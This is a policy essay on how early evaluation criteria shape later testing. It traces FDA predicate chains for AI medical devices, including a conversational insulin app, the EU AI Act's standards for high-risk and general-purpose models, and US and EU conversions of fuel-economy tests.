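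A predicate without AI can still be a fair comparison. If an older program measures the volume of a heart chamber with hand-written rules and a newer one uses a neural network, evaluators can check both against the same expert measurements. A change of task is more worrying. Muehlematter and colleagues found that tasks changed frequently along the predicate chains, especially in radiology, and considered this a safety concern. A program that finds lung nodules could have the same sensitivity as one that finds fractures, but that would be very little evidence that it was good enough for nodules.

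Small differences can also add up. If reviewers always accepted a sensitivity up to two percentage points below the predicate's, sensitivity could fall from 95% to 87% over four clearances, even though every device had passed. Neither study shows that this has happened, and newer devices may well be better than their predecessors.

There is also little direct evidence of harm. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI part of a device. But recalls depend on somebody noticing a fault, and a hospital could easily fail to notice a program that misses slightly more fractures than it should. Trials would be more informative, but they are rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found only six randomised trials in the FDA's summaries of 691 AI devices from 1995 to 2023.

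Most of the predicates are recent. In the 2024 group, the median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and only 14 of the 141 were used for more than one new device that year. So although the rule that a new device must resemble an older one has lasted since 1976, the older devices are not a fixed standard that every new device has to meet.

### From a doctor's calculator to a talking app

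UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A chain of small comparisons with earlier devices, called predicates, links it to a calculator that physicians used in 2001. The table draws on the FDA's files for UpDoc and on two earlier files that Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, has republished as *d-Nav System* and *Intelligent Dosing System for Insulin-My Insulin Doser*.

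| Device | Year | User | How data gets in | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRxF Intelligent Dosing System | 2001 | Physicians, for any drug | Physician enters it | Performance tests |
| My Insulin Doser | 2008 | Patients at home, for insulin only | Patient enters it | Performance tests, a comprehension study with 55 people and a nursing-home study |
| d-Nav | 2019 | Adults with type 2 diabetes | Patient enters it or a glucose meter sends it | Software and usability tests |
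| UpDoc | 2025 | Adults with type 2 diabetes | As for d-Nav, or by voice or chat | Software, security and usability tests |

Each maker only had to compare its device with the previous one. The makers of My Insulin Doser pointed out that it used the same algorithm as the physicians' version and differed only in being for one patient and one drug. But their own comparison also showed that the user had changed from a health professional to a patient, and the setting from a clinic to a home. The d-Nav app could then send a patient a changed dose without the prescriber's approval, and UpDoc added conversation.

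The last three devices all belong to a class called "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which the FDA defines as a device for calculating normal lung-function values. The FDA therefore judged a conversational insulin app under a regulation whose definition does not cover insulin or conversation. This mismatch may be harmless, since the class also has a product code for drug-dose calculators.

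The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes UpDoc's intended use as the same as d-Nav's. Its comparison table shows only two differences, the supported insulins and a plan for future changes. UpDoc's own summary includes voice and chat among the key differences and states that the company did no clinical testing for the application. Stanford researchers had already run a randomised trial of a voice-based system for adjusting insulin, which provided some relevant evidence.

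A 20% threshold for dose changes appears throughout the chain of devices. The 2001 calculator warned physicians when a dose was more than 20% above or below the previous one, and My Insulin Doser gave patients the same warning. In d-Nav, 20% became a limit on most changes, and in UpDoc it is the default limit, which the doctor can change. The figure may have persisted because of path dependence or because it is a sensible limit. The filings include no comparison with other limits.

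In June 2026 UpDoc announced that its app was the first FDA-cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, the model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that the public FDA file does not identify a language model. It also notes that it was unclear whether the announcement referred to the clearance in that file or a newer one.

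The announcement seems to conflict with what a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, in September: that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. Both statements could be true if the FDA does not count a model that only collects information, or if the version it cleared had no such model. Better labels on the FDA's list would help. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the agency plans to look for ways to tag devices that use foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

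The old class may also be influencing how companies design new products. Innolitics advises companies that want to avoid the De Novo route to put a conversational "shell" around a fixed procedure and keep the model away from the final clinical decision. This is probably good for safety as well as convenient, because testers can check a fixed formula thoroughly. But it moves the risk to the conversational shell, which the older devices did not have. If a patient reports a glucose level of "one fifteen" and the software records 150, even a perfect formula will use the wrong number. UpDoc's usability studies included patients, and the FDA was satisfied with them, but its summary gives no error rate for speech.

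### What generative AI does to the old concepts

The FDA has discussed generative AI at length but has not yet written rules for it. In November 2024 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting on the subject, and the FDA stated in its briefing document that it was not proposing a change of policy. A second meeting, a year later, dealt with mental health. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI* reports that experts at that meeting wanted a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products.

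In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper and asked for comments. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's web page for the paper, says the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The agency received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Regulators can still judge a finished product by its intended use. A company can declare that its software drafts reports on chest X-rays, and the FDA can test it for that. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the maker would have to evaluate the finished device even if another company supplied the model inside it.

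Regulating by declared use works badly when people use a general-purpose product for something its maker never declared. Steptoe notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, over a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, yet the FDA has not reviewed any chatbot for that use. The approach can also draw an odd line between one model's abilities. Many current models can both read a radiology image and turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* explains that, under revised guidance on decision-support software, a program that drafts the report may escape device regulation, while one that reads the image does not.

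The idea of a fixed task fits general-purpose models less well because, as Wang and colleagues argued, they have no single task for testers to check. A language model may also answer the same question differently when asked twice. In its discussion paper, quoted by Digital Health Insights, the FDA accepts that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may be unsuitable for such models.

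Sensitivity and specificity are useful for evaluating parts of a generative system's work. Suppose a program drafts a report on an X-ray that shows a fracture and a small lung nodule. The draft mentions the fracture, misses the nodule and describes the heart as "possibly enlarged". Evaluators can calculate separate sensitivities for fractures and nodules, but they first have to decide which findings to check, how to count "possibly", and how much worse it is to miss a nodule than to misdescribe a heart. Comparing the program with a predicate device that only detects fractures doesn't help them make these decisions.

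Even for existing devices, Almarie and colleagues found both measures in only 49 of the 168 summaries from 2024. This is partly because some AI devices do jobs for which neither measure is suitable, such as sharpening an image or outlining an organ.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests evaluating generative AI somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards evaluate doctors. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes two stages. The maker would first test the device on benchmarks of clinical knowledge, safety and other abilities, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the software alongside clinicians without affecting anyone's care.

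The second stage matters because exams designed for people, such as the bar exam, may not show what a model lacks. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has noted that static benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in practice.

Lenz, who works for a law firm that advises device makers, thinks the two stages are largely new names for checks that makers already do. Lenz also objects that the paper does not explain how a maker should decide what results are good enough. This is a serious gap, because the threshold now comes from the predicate, the program already on sale that the new one has to match. If the FDA stops comparing a device with its predecessor, it will need another threshold, such as the performance of an average radiologist, and people will disagree about what that should be.

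### New classes and planned changes

The FDA already has a way to approve a device that resembles nothing on the market. Under De Novo, the maker presents evidence about the device itself, and the FDA can create a new class with special controls written for it. Later devices can then use the new device as a predicate, which starts another chain of comparisons. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* found 48 devices in six product categories for AI that detects, diagnoses or prioritises cases. Four had come through De Novo and the other 44 through 510(k).

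De Novo can therefore replace an outdated criterion, but it also gives the first product of a new kind a lasting influence on later ones. If the first approved report-drafting program covered only chest X-rays, the FDA might write special controls based on a list of chest findings. Makers of later, more general programs would then have a reason to present them as chest X-ray tools with added features.

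A company that is first with a new kind of device also waits longer for review. In 2024 the median De Novo review took 372 days, compared with 151 for the 510(k) route, which competitors can use afterwards. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive about the lack of guidance on generative AI, said that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". By Mesko's count, only three of the 163 devices added to the FDA's list in the latest year came through De Novo.

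Makers of AI devices may seldom use De Novo because most of these devices read medical images, and many probably do resemble something already on sale. But there is also some evidence that makers avoid it. According to a petition described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, manufacturers often limit their products to narrowly defined tasks for the American market. The petition is a request to exempt some radiology software from 510(k), so this is an advocate's account, but the claim is easy to check by comparing what the same product offers in Europe and the United States.

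Another way to loosen the rules is a predetermined change control plan. The maker lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them, which shows that regulators can sometimes adapt an old process without a new law. Only 28 of the 168 devices from 2024 had a plan.

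UpDoc's plan allows the company to add new insulins, languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and new ways of entering data. Every change must preserve the fixed dosing logic, and glucose readings from a new source must exactly match the values a patient would have typed. The company could not use the plan to let a language model choose doses. The plan speeds up changes within the device's cleared limits by reducing the need for repeated reviews, but those limits still come from the decision that UpDoc was equivalent to its predicate, d-Nav.

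Such plans may also be difficult to write for generative AI. A maker can specify in advance what will happen when it adds an insulin, but it can't easily do this when an outside supplier replaces the model its product runs on, because the change might alter thousands of answers in small ways. The FDA has asked for ideas on how makers could detect and control these updates. It has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential files about their models, which device makers could then cite.

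The discussion paper raises the larger possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would bring the FDA closer to what the Institute of Medicine recommended and give less weight to the comparison with a predicate. Lenz points out that the agency has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to adopt them. It is now trying one in a pilot programme, TEMPO, which exempts some digital products from authorisation before sale while their makers collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

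The FDA has also given several generative products "breakthrough" status, which offers closer contact with reviewers and faster review, but not permission to sell. The most recent is software that drafts radiology reports, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). If the FDA authorises a product of this kind through De Novo, the special controls it sets will become the starting point for the next company's application.

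## The EU AI Act and the idea of intended purpose

European law on AI also starts from the use a maker declares for its product, but makers compare the product with written requirements rather than with a predicate device. Official standards are meant to turn those requirements into tests. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act followed this pattern in April 2021. ChatGPT came out about a year and a half later, and general-purpose models became popular while lawmakers were still negotiating a law that suited narrow systems.

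### Rules borrowed from product safety

The EU has regulated many products in this way since 1985. Under this "New Approach", a law contains only "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explains in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For example, EU law bans parts small enough to swallow in toys for children under three. Under the standard for toys, a part fails if it fits inside a small cylinder roughly as wide as a young child's throat.

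Private standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. If the Commission decides that a standard covers the legal requirements, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Products that meet the cited standard then have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can usually prove compliance another way, but it then has to defend its own choice of tests.

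The AI Act applies the same system to software. A company states its product's intended purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, and this purpose largely determines the risk class. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring to uses with little or no risk.

Most of the rules apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its purpose is on a list that includes scoring exams, assessing borrowers and sorting CVs. Its maker must then meet requirements, including those on data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and show this through a conformity assessment.

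### A separate chapter for general-purpose models

If the 2021 proposal had become law unchanged, most of its rules would not have applied to a large language model that a company released as a "general assistant", because general assistance is not on the high-risk list. Customers could still have used the model to mark exams or sort CVs. If regulators had instead judged the model by everything customers might do with it, the company would have had to test it for every high-risk use without knowing which exams it would mark or which jobs the CVs would be for.

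The proposal did not mention general-purpose models. In December 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, tried to extend the existing scheme to them. Its draft applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and left the Commission to work out how. The European Parliament wanted separate duties for the developers of large models. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed to give general-purpose models their own chapter, and the Act was published in July 2024.

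The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Developers of general-purpose models have basic duties, such as documenting how they tested the model and telling companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, though there are exemptions for some open-source models. Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that its abilities or wide use could cause large-scale harm.

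The simplest criterion for systemic risk is the amount of computing used in training. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers often estimate this number with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

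A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, and nobody has to agree on how to measure intelligence. But compute measures how much calculation went into training rather than what the model can do, and better training methods can give a small new model the abilities of a large old one. Exceeding the threshold therefore creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can dispute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering evidence such as benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of businesses that use it. It can also change the threshold without a new law.

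The developer of a model in this group must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. A Code of Practice from July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, gives the details. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; people losing control of the AI; and harmful manipulation. Developers define levels of risk in advance and explain which ones they would accept. They can use a range of methods, including sets of questions and uplift trials.

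These criteria draw little on the ones for narrow systems. The Council's draft would have made the old requirements the starting point for general-purpose models, but the negotiators chose a different approach. This is evidence against the claim that early criteria shape how regulators judge later systems, at least while a law is still in draft.

### The missing standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to develop standards for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's briefing, they missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August.

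The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set the second deadline when it renewed the request after the Act had become law. The request covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission updated the details to match the final Act but kept the 2023 scope and list of subjects, which were set before negotiators had agreed on the chapter for general-purpose models. The request therefore still covers only high-risk systems.

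CEN and CENELEC then took unusual steps to finish the work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 their technical board postponed all new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request until the public consultation on the requested standards was over. Two weeks later the board asked small groups of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. It also allowed the committee to publish a standard without the usual final vote if the vote at the consultation stage was positive.

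Some of the committee's experts had concerns about these decisions. CEN and CENELEC (2025) call the shortcut exceptional and temporary, and promise that where they skip the final vote, they will address comments from the consultation in the standard's next version. A standard could therefore come into use with faults that commenters had already found, much as the Orange Book's managers froze a text with known flaws.

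By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had come out, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it came into force. The standard covers how a company that provides AI systems should organise its work, and does not set a level of accuracy for a product. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it is mainly for providers of high-risk systems. Other standards may take much longer. iTeh's catalogue entry for the draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027.

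The Commission could have saved time by accepting ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard already available in 2023, but it refused because the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. In February 2025 the Commission also reviewed all the European drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Part of the delay therefore comes from officials rejecting early criteria that did not fit instead of becoming locked into them.

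The late standards led lawmakers to amend the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, blames late standards, among other things, for making compliance harder than expected. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the changes, with 174 abstentions. The amended law gives makers of high-risk systems at least another year:

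| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the list, such as sorting CVs | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It recommends the Code of Practice as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the Parliament's briefing notes that only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity. A developer can cite the Code as evidence that it has followed the law but cannot rely on that presumption if the Commission disagrees.

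In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman about who writes the standards. It said that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that it did not hold information on the experts' employers. It cited a questionnaire according to which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee, and argued that the work needs industry's expertise.

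On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission does not have to comply. More openness would help people check whether a company was defending a test because its own product already passed, and would let outsiders object earlier to a test that suits only older systems. Outsiders can now comment on a draft during the public consultation, when much of the work is done.

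### What the technical standards measure

ISO/IEC 4213 is the international standard that most directly covers measuring accuracy. Its first version, from 2022, covers only classification, in which a system sorts things into categories. The tester compares the system's answers with the correct ones and calculates several scores.

Suppose a program sorts 1,000 job applications, of which experienced recruiters consider 200 suitable. The program shortlists 220, including 160 of the suitable ones. Its recall, also called sensitivity, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its shortlist that is suitable, is about 73%. Its accuracy, the share of all applications it sorts correctly, is 90%. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a program that rejected everyone would still score 80%. The standard also covers measures such as speed and energy use, and systems that give an item several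 labels.

A new edition was still in development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. Judging by its title, the new edition adds regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation, none of which involves writing free text.

Robustness standards have a similar limit. ISO defines robustness as a system's ability to keep its level of performance under any circumstances, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess it in neural networks. For example, a tester might change the layout of the 1,000 CVs and see how far recall falls. But this requires a measure of performance, so robustness is hard to test when accuracy is hard to measure.

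In late 2025 the European committee had a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, with concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. A notice from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, describes its contents as "high-level horizontal requirements". Requirements this general could apply to a language model, but they would probably let the company largely choose its own tests.

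By July 2026 the Luxembourg data sheet listed prEN 18229-2 as a transparency standard. The only European draft on the sheet with "accuracy" in its title was about computer vision. The sheet listed only 17 of the committee's 35 projects, so general work on accuracy may be continuing under another number.

Standards experts are also working on open-ended output, mostly at ISO. ISO/IEC 23282 will cover how to evaluate language-processing systems, and the European committee has registered it as a joint project. The ETUC newsletter also lists ISO projects on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and on judging the quality of systems that answer text prompts with text. By October 2026 none of these had become a harmonised standard.

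It may be difficult for any test of free text to become an official standard. The Commission plans to review standards with a checklist that requires reproducible tests, objectively verifiable results and no room for arbitrary choices. A count of correctly sorted CVs easily meets these requirements. A panel of people judging summaries might give a different verdict the second time, and so might a language model used as a grader. The checklist is reasonable, since a company should not pass or fail because of who graded its product, but it also makes it easier for a test with right answers to get official status than for one that relies on judgement.

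### Screening job applicants

Suppose a software firm builds a CV-screening product on another company's general-purpose model, and a supermarket chain uses it to fill jobs. The Act treats the three companies differently:

| Company | Role under the Act | Testing | Official guidance on testing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documents its own tests and, if the model poses systemic risk, evaluates those risks | Code of Practice |
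| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Tests accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and checks its data for bias | A harmonised standard on quality management, but none on accuracy, robustness or bias |
| Supermarket chain | User of a high-risk system | No technical tests before use, but must follow the instructions and monitor the system | No harmonised standard |

The duties of the software firm and the supermarket start in December 2027. The firm will then carry out its own conformity assessment, because the Act does not require an outside body to assess hiring systems. The Act requires a level of accuracy "appropriate" for the purpose but sets no minimum figure. The firm has to state in the instructions how accurate the product is and how it measured this. A firm with the results in the example above could advertise 90% accuracy, and the supermarket would need to know the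 recall to realise that the program missed a fifth of the suitable people.

The developer knows the most about the model, but its most demanding tests cover weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers. Discrimination in hiring is not one of the four risks named in the Code, so the software firm has to look for it, often without being able to inspect the model or its training data.

Now suppose the product writes a paragraph about each applicant and a recruiter makes the shortlist. One paragraph omits an applicant's five years of experience in a similar shop, and the recruiter rejects that person. The product hasn't classified anyone, so a tester using the measures in ISO/IEC 4213 would have no wrong classification to count. The Act still covers the product because the product's purpose is to help evaluate applicants. The firm would have to design its own test for missing information, or wait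 for one of the newer standards.

A supermarket manager might also skip the product and paste CVs into an ordinary chatbot whose maker never declared hiring as a purpose. Under the Act, a company that changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The supermarket could therefore become responsible for the software firm's tests, although it knows less about the model than either of the other companies. This rule closes a loophole in principle, but authorities could enforce it only if they found out what the manager was doing.

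### Did the early design lock in later testing?

The best evidence for lock-in is where the standards effort went. The Commission fixed the list of subjects while the Act was still a proposal and kept it after the law had changed. CEN and CENELEC then held back other new projects so that their experts could finish that list. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that European standards already take six years on average and that a plan would cut this to four. If work on a standard for general-purpose models has to wait for the list to be finished, the standard could arrive very late, and developers of those models cannot get a presumption of conformity until it does.

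However, makers of high-risk systems have gained little legal certainty from this work. Developers of general-purpose models had a detailed Code within a year of the Act entering into force, while makers of CV-screening software are still waiting for an official way to measure accuracy. The delay also means that nobody is locked into an official test yet. Rushing standards for the most capable models might also have been a mistake, as Roberts and Ziosi's "trailing-edge" proposal implies, because experts still disagree about how to test them.

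The separate chapter is the best evidence against lock-in. Negotiators agreed on it two years and eight months after the original proposal, although its rules did not apply until August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for another year, but it is now using the chapter. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

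But the negotiators were changing a draft. No company had yet bought software, trained staff or obtained a certificate to comply with it, so changing it disrupted little. The 2026 amendment is a better test because it changed a law already in force, and the results were mixed. Lawmakers tied one part of the Act more closely to intended purpose. An AI system now counts as a safety component only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

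 Software that a maker intends only for convenience or efficiency does not serve a safety function, even inside a regulated product.

Another provision of the same amendment relies less on intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems that makers intend for this use, as well as any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lacks adequate safeguards. The maker of a general-purpose image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban by declaring a harmless purpose. This approach is easiest to apply when lawmakers can name the output they want to prevent, because testers can then try to produce it. It would be harder to apply to a misleading summary of a CV, which may look much like a good one.

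## Changing a test that laws and products depend on

Negotiators could rewrite much of the AI Act because nobody yet depended on the draft. Car regulators had a harder job replacing their tests of fuel use, because manufacturers had spent decades designing cars to do well on them and governments had written legal limits in terms of the results. The United States changed its method for one purpose and kept the old one for another. The European Union replaced its test completely and converted the limits.

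### One car, two official figures

A 1975 US energy law requires manufacturers to show each car's fuel economy on a label and to meet a federal standard for the average across all the cars they sell. Both figures originally came from the same two laboratory tests, according to *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles* (2006), the rule in which the Environmental Protection Agency changed the labels. In each test the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds. The city pattern dates from the mid-1960s and represents a commute in Los Angeles. The highway pattern dates from 1974 and never goes above about 60 miles per hour.

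Some of the tests' limits came from the equipment of the time. The tests required gentler acceleration than drivers already used, because the rollers could not handle more. By 2006 better rollers had removed that constraint, but the tests still had the same limit.

Driving had also changed. By the 2000s Americans drove about 28% of their miles at over 60 miles per hour. The laboratory tested cars at 75°F with the air conditioning off, but only about a fifth of real driving took place between 70 and 80°F. Buyers often got fewer miles per gallon (mpg) than the label listed.

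EPA first dealt with this in 1984 by taking 10% off the city result and 22% off the highway result. In 2005 Congress told the agency to revise the method, and from the 2008 model year EPA calculated the labels with a method based on five tests. The three added tests cover fast and aggressive driving, hot weather with the air conditioning on, and driving at 20°F. EPA also takes off 9.5% for conditions the lab tests don't reproduce, such as wind and hills. City figures fell by about 12% on average and highway figures by about 8%, but city figures for some hybrids fell by as much as 30%.

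The fleet standard still uses the old tests. The U.S. Code's *Calculation of average fuel economy* requires EPA to measure passenger cars with the procedures of model year 1975, "or procedures that give comparable results", but exempts fuel economy labels.

To convert old results into new label figures, EPA fitted curves to data from 615 recent vehicles. For 2008 models the curves were:

city label = 1 / (0.003259 + 1.1805 / city test result)

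highway label = 1 / (0.001376 + 1.3466 / highway test result)

Suppose a car gets 25 mpg on the city test and 35 on the highway test. The last column combines the two, assuming that 55% of the miles are in the city:

| Figure | City | Highway | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result, used for the fleet standard | 25.0 | 35.0 | 28.7 |
| Label under the 1984 method | 22.5 | 27.3 | 24.4 |
| Label under the 2008 curves | 19.8 | 25.1 | 21.9 |

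The government counts the same car as 28.7 mpg for fleet compliance, about 31% more than the combined label figure. The standard for passenger cars was 27.5 mpg for most of the 1990s and 2000s. A manufacturer that sold only this car would have met that standard on the old tests but missed it badly on the new method.

Freezing the test therefore protects manufacturers from an agency tightening the standard by changing the method. It also gives them little reason to save fuel in ways the old tests cannot detect, such as fitting a more efficient air conditioner. Regulators have tried to make up for this with special adjustments. NHTSA's proposal for new standards, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), left those adjustments out of its calculations.

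Officials finished that rule in September 2026. They expect new vehicles to average 34.9 mpg by model year 2031, compared with 50.4 mpg in an earlier projection, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). So an agency could sharply lower the standard under existing law, but it would need Congress's permission to stop using the 1975 test procedures.

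### What the new labels cost

EPA estimated that changing the labels would cost the whole industry only about $0.7 million a year at first, and $1.4 million to $1.7 million a year from 2011, when manufacturers had to start running the full set of tests on some of their cars. Until then, they could use the curves instead. A new laboratory for cold tests cost about $10 million, but manufacturers already ran all three extra tests on some cars to check their exhaust emissions.

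Until June 2007, EPA also let manufacturers print the old figure in small type beside the new one, so that buyers could compare a 2008 model with a 2007 model on the same lot.

Deciding on the change took much longer than making it. EPA reported in 1993 that the city test left out a good deal of real driving, but it was studying pollution at the time, and the labels kept the 1984 method for another 14 years.

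### Europe converts the limits

Europe's old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), was a gentle 20-minute driving pattern averaging about 34 km/h. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars on the road used about 9% more fuel than their official figures in 2001 and about 40% more by the mid-2010s. The gap grew because manufacturers had learned to make better use of the test's tolerances, as driving habits cannot have changed enough in 15 years to explain it.

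In 2014, a United Nations forum adopted WLTP, a longer test with higher driving speeds. The EU applied it to new models from September 2017 and to nearly all new cars a year later. But the EU's carbon dioxide limits up to 2020 were based on the old test, NEDC, so officials used software to estimate each car's NEDC result.

From 2021 the EU converted the limits instead. Each manufacturer's starting point came from its own results in 2020:

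new target = new-test average × (old target / old-test average)

Suppose a manufacturer had a target of 95 grams per kilometre, and its cars averaged 100 on the old test and 120 on the new one. Its new target would be 120 × 95/100, or 114. It would be about 5% over its target on either test.

Under this formula, a manufacturer with a worse result on the new test in 2020 gets a higher target, which is easier to meet. If the same firm had declared 126 grams instead of 120, its target would have risen to almost 120. In 2018 the European Commission found signs that some manufacturers were declaring more than they had measured, and lawmakers then based the calculation on measured values.

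Europe's approach was more disruptive than the American one. Manufacturers could not get all their models through the new test in time. In September 2018, new car registrations in the EU were almost a quarter lower than a year earlier, partly because dealers had rushed to register older stock in August. But the EU now has one test for both purposes.

The new test still understates fuel use and emissions. In 2024 the Commission reported, using data from fuel meters inside cars, that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel than their WLTP figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, mainly because drivers charged them less often than the test assumed. Converting a limit to the new test can keep it equally strict without correcting a bad assumption in that test.

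### When old scores can be converted

Both conversions started by comparing old and new test results for the same cars. The EPA used this comparison to translate label figures but kept the old tests for the fleet standard. The EU used its comparison to translate the limits themselves, so it could drop the old test. A regulator who wants to replace a test completely would do as the EU did and run both tests on the same products, estimate how the scores relate, translate the limits, and then stop running the old test.

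The rebuilt ImageNet test shows how this could work for AI. Recht and colleagues fitted a line relating models' scores on the old images to their scores on the new ones. A regulator could use that line to convert a pass mark of 75% on the old images to about 63% on the new ones. ResNet-152, which would fail the new test at 75%, would then pass both tests.

This works because models do the same task with similar pictures in both tests. Suppose instead that 30 coding models take an old test of whether their code runs and a new one of whether a project's maintainer would accept it, and that the correlation between the scores is 0.5. The old scores then account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones (0.5 squared). A regulator could still fit a line to the results, but two models with the same old score might get very different new ones. It would be better to base the new pass mark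 on how much bad code is tolerable.

A relation that held for older products may not hold for a new kind. Of EPA's 615 vehicles, 14 were hybrids and one was a diesel. Honda objected that nobody had checked the new formulas on individual vehicles and that they might penalise efficient technology. EPA replied that the larger drop for hybrids was real. Many hybrids saved fuel by switching off the engine in traffic but kept it running when the heater was on, and the old tests were run with the heater off.

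A hybrid that gets 60 mpg on the old city test would have an old label of 54 mpg, and the curve gives it 43.6 mpg. If the full set of tests put it 30% below the old label, the true figure would be 37.8 mpg, so the curve would overstate it by almost 6 mpg. Converting scores from narrow AI systems to general-purpose models carries the same risk on a larger scale, because general-purpose models differ from the older systems in many more ways than a hybrid differs from a petrol car.

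Conversion also fails when the old test is saturated. If every model scores between 98% and 99%, those scores are almost useless for predicting how the models will do on a harder test. Similarly, if only some developers prepared their models for the old test, those models will score lower on the new one than the conversion predicts.

A regulator can usually find a five-year-old car to test, but companies withdraw old AI models, sometimes within a year or two. Someone therefore has to run both the old and new tests while the models are still available, which means building the new test before the old one stops working.

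### Acting too early or too late

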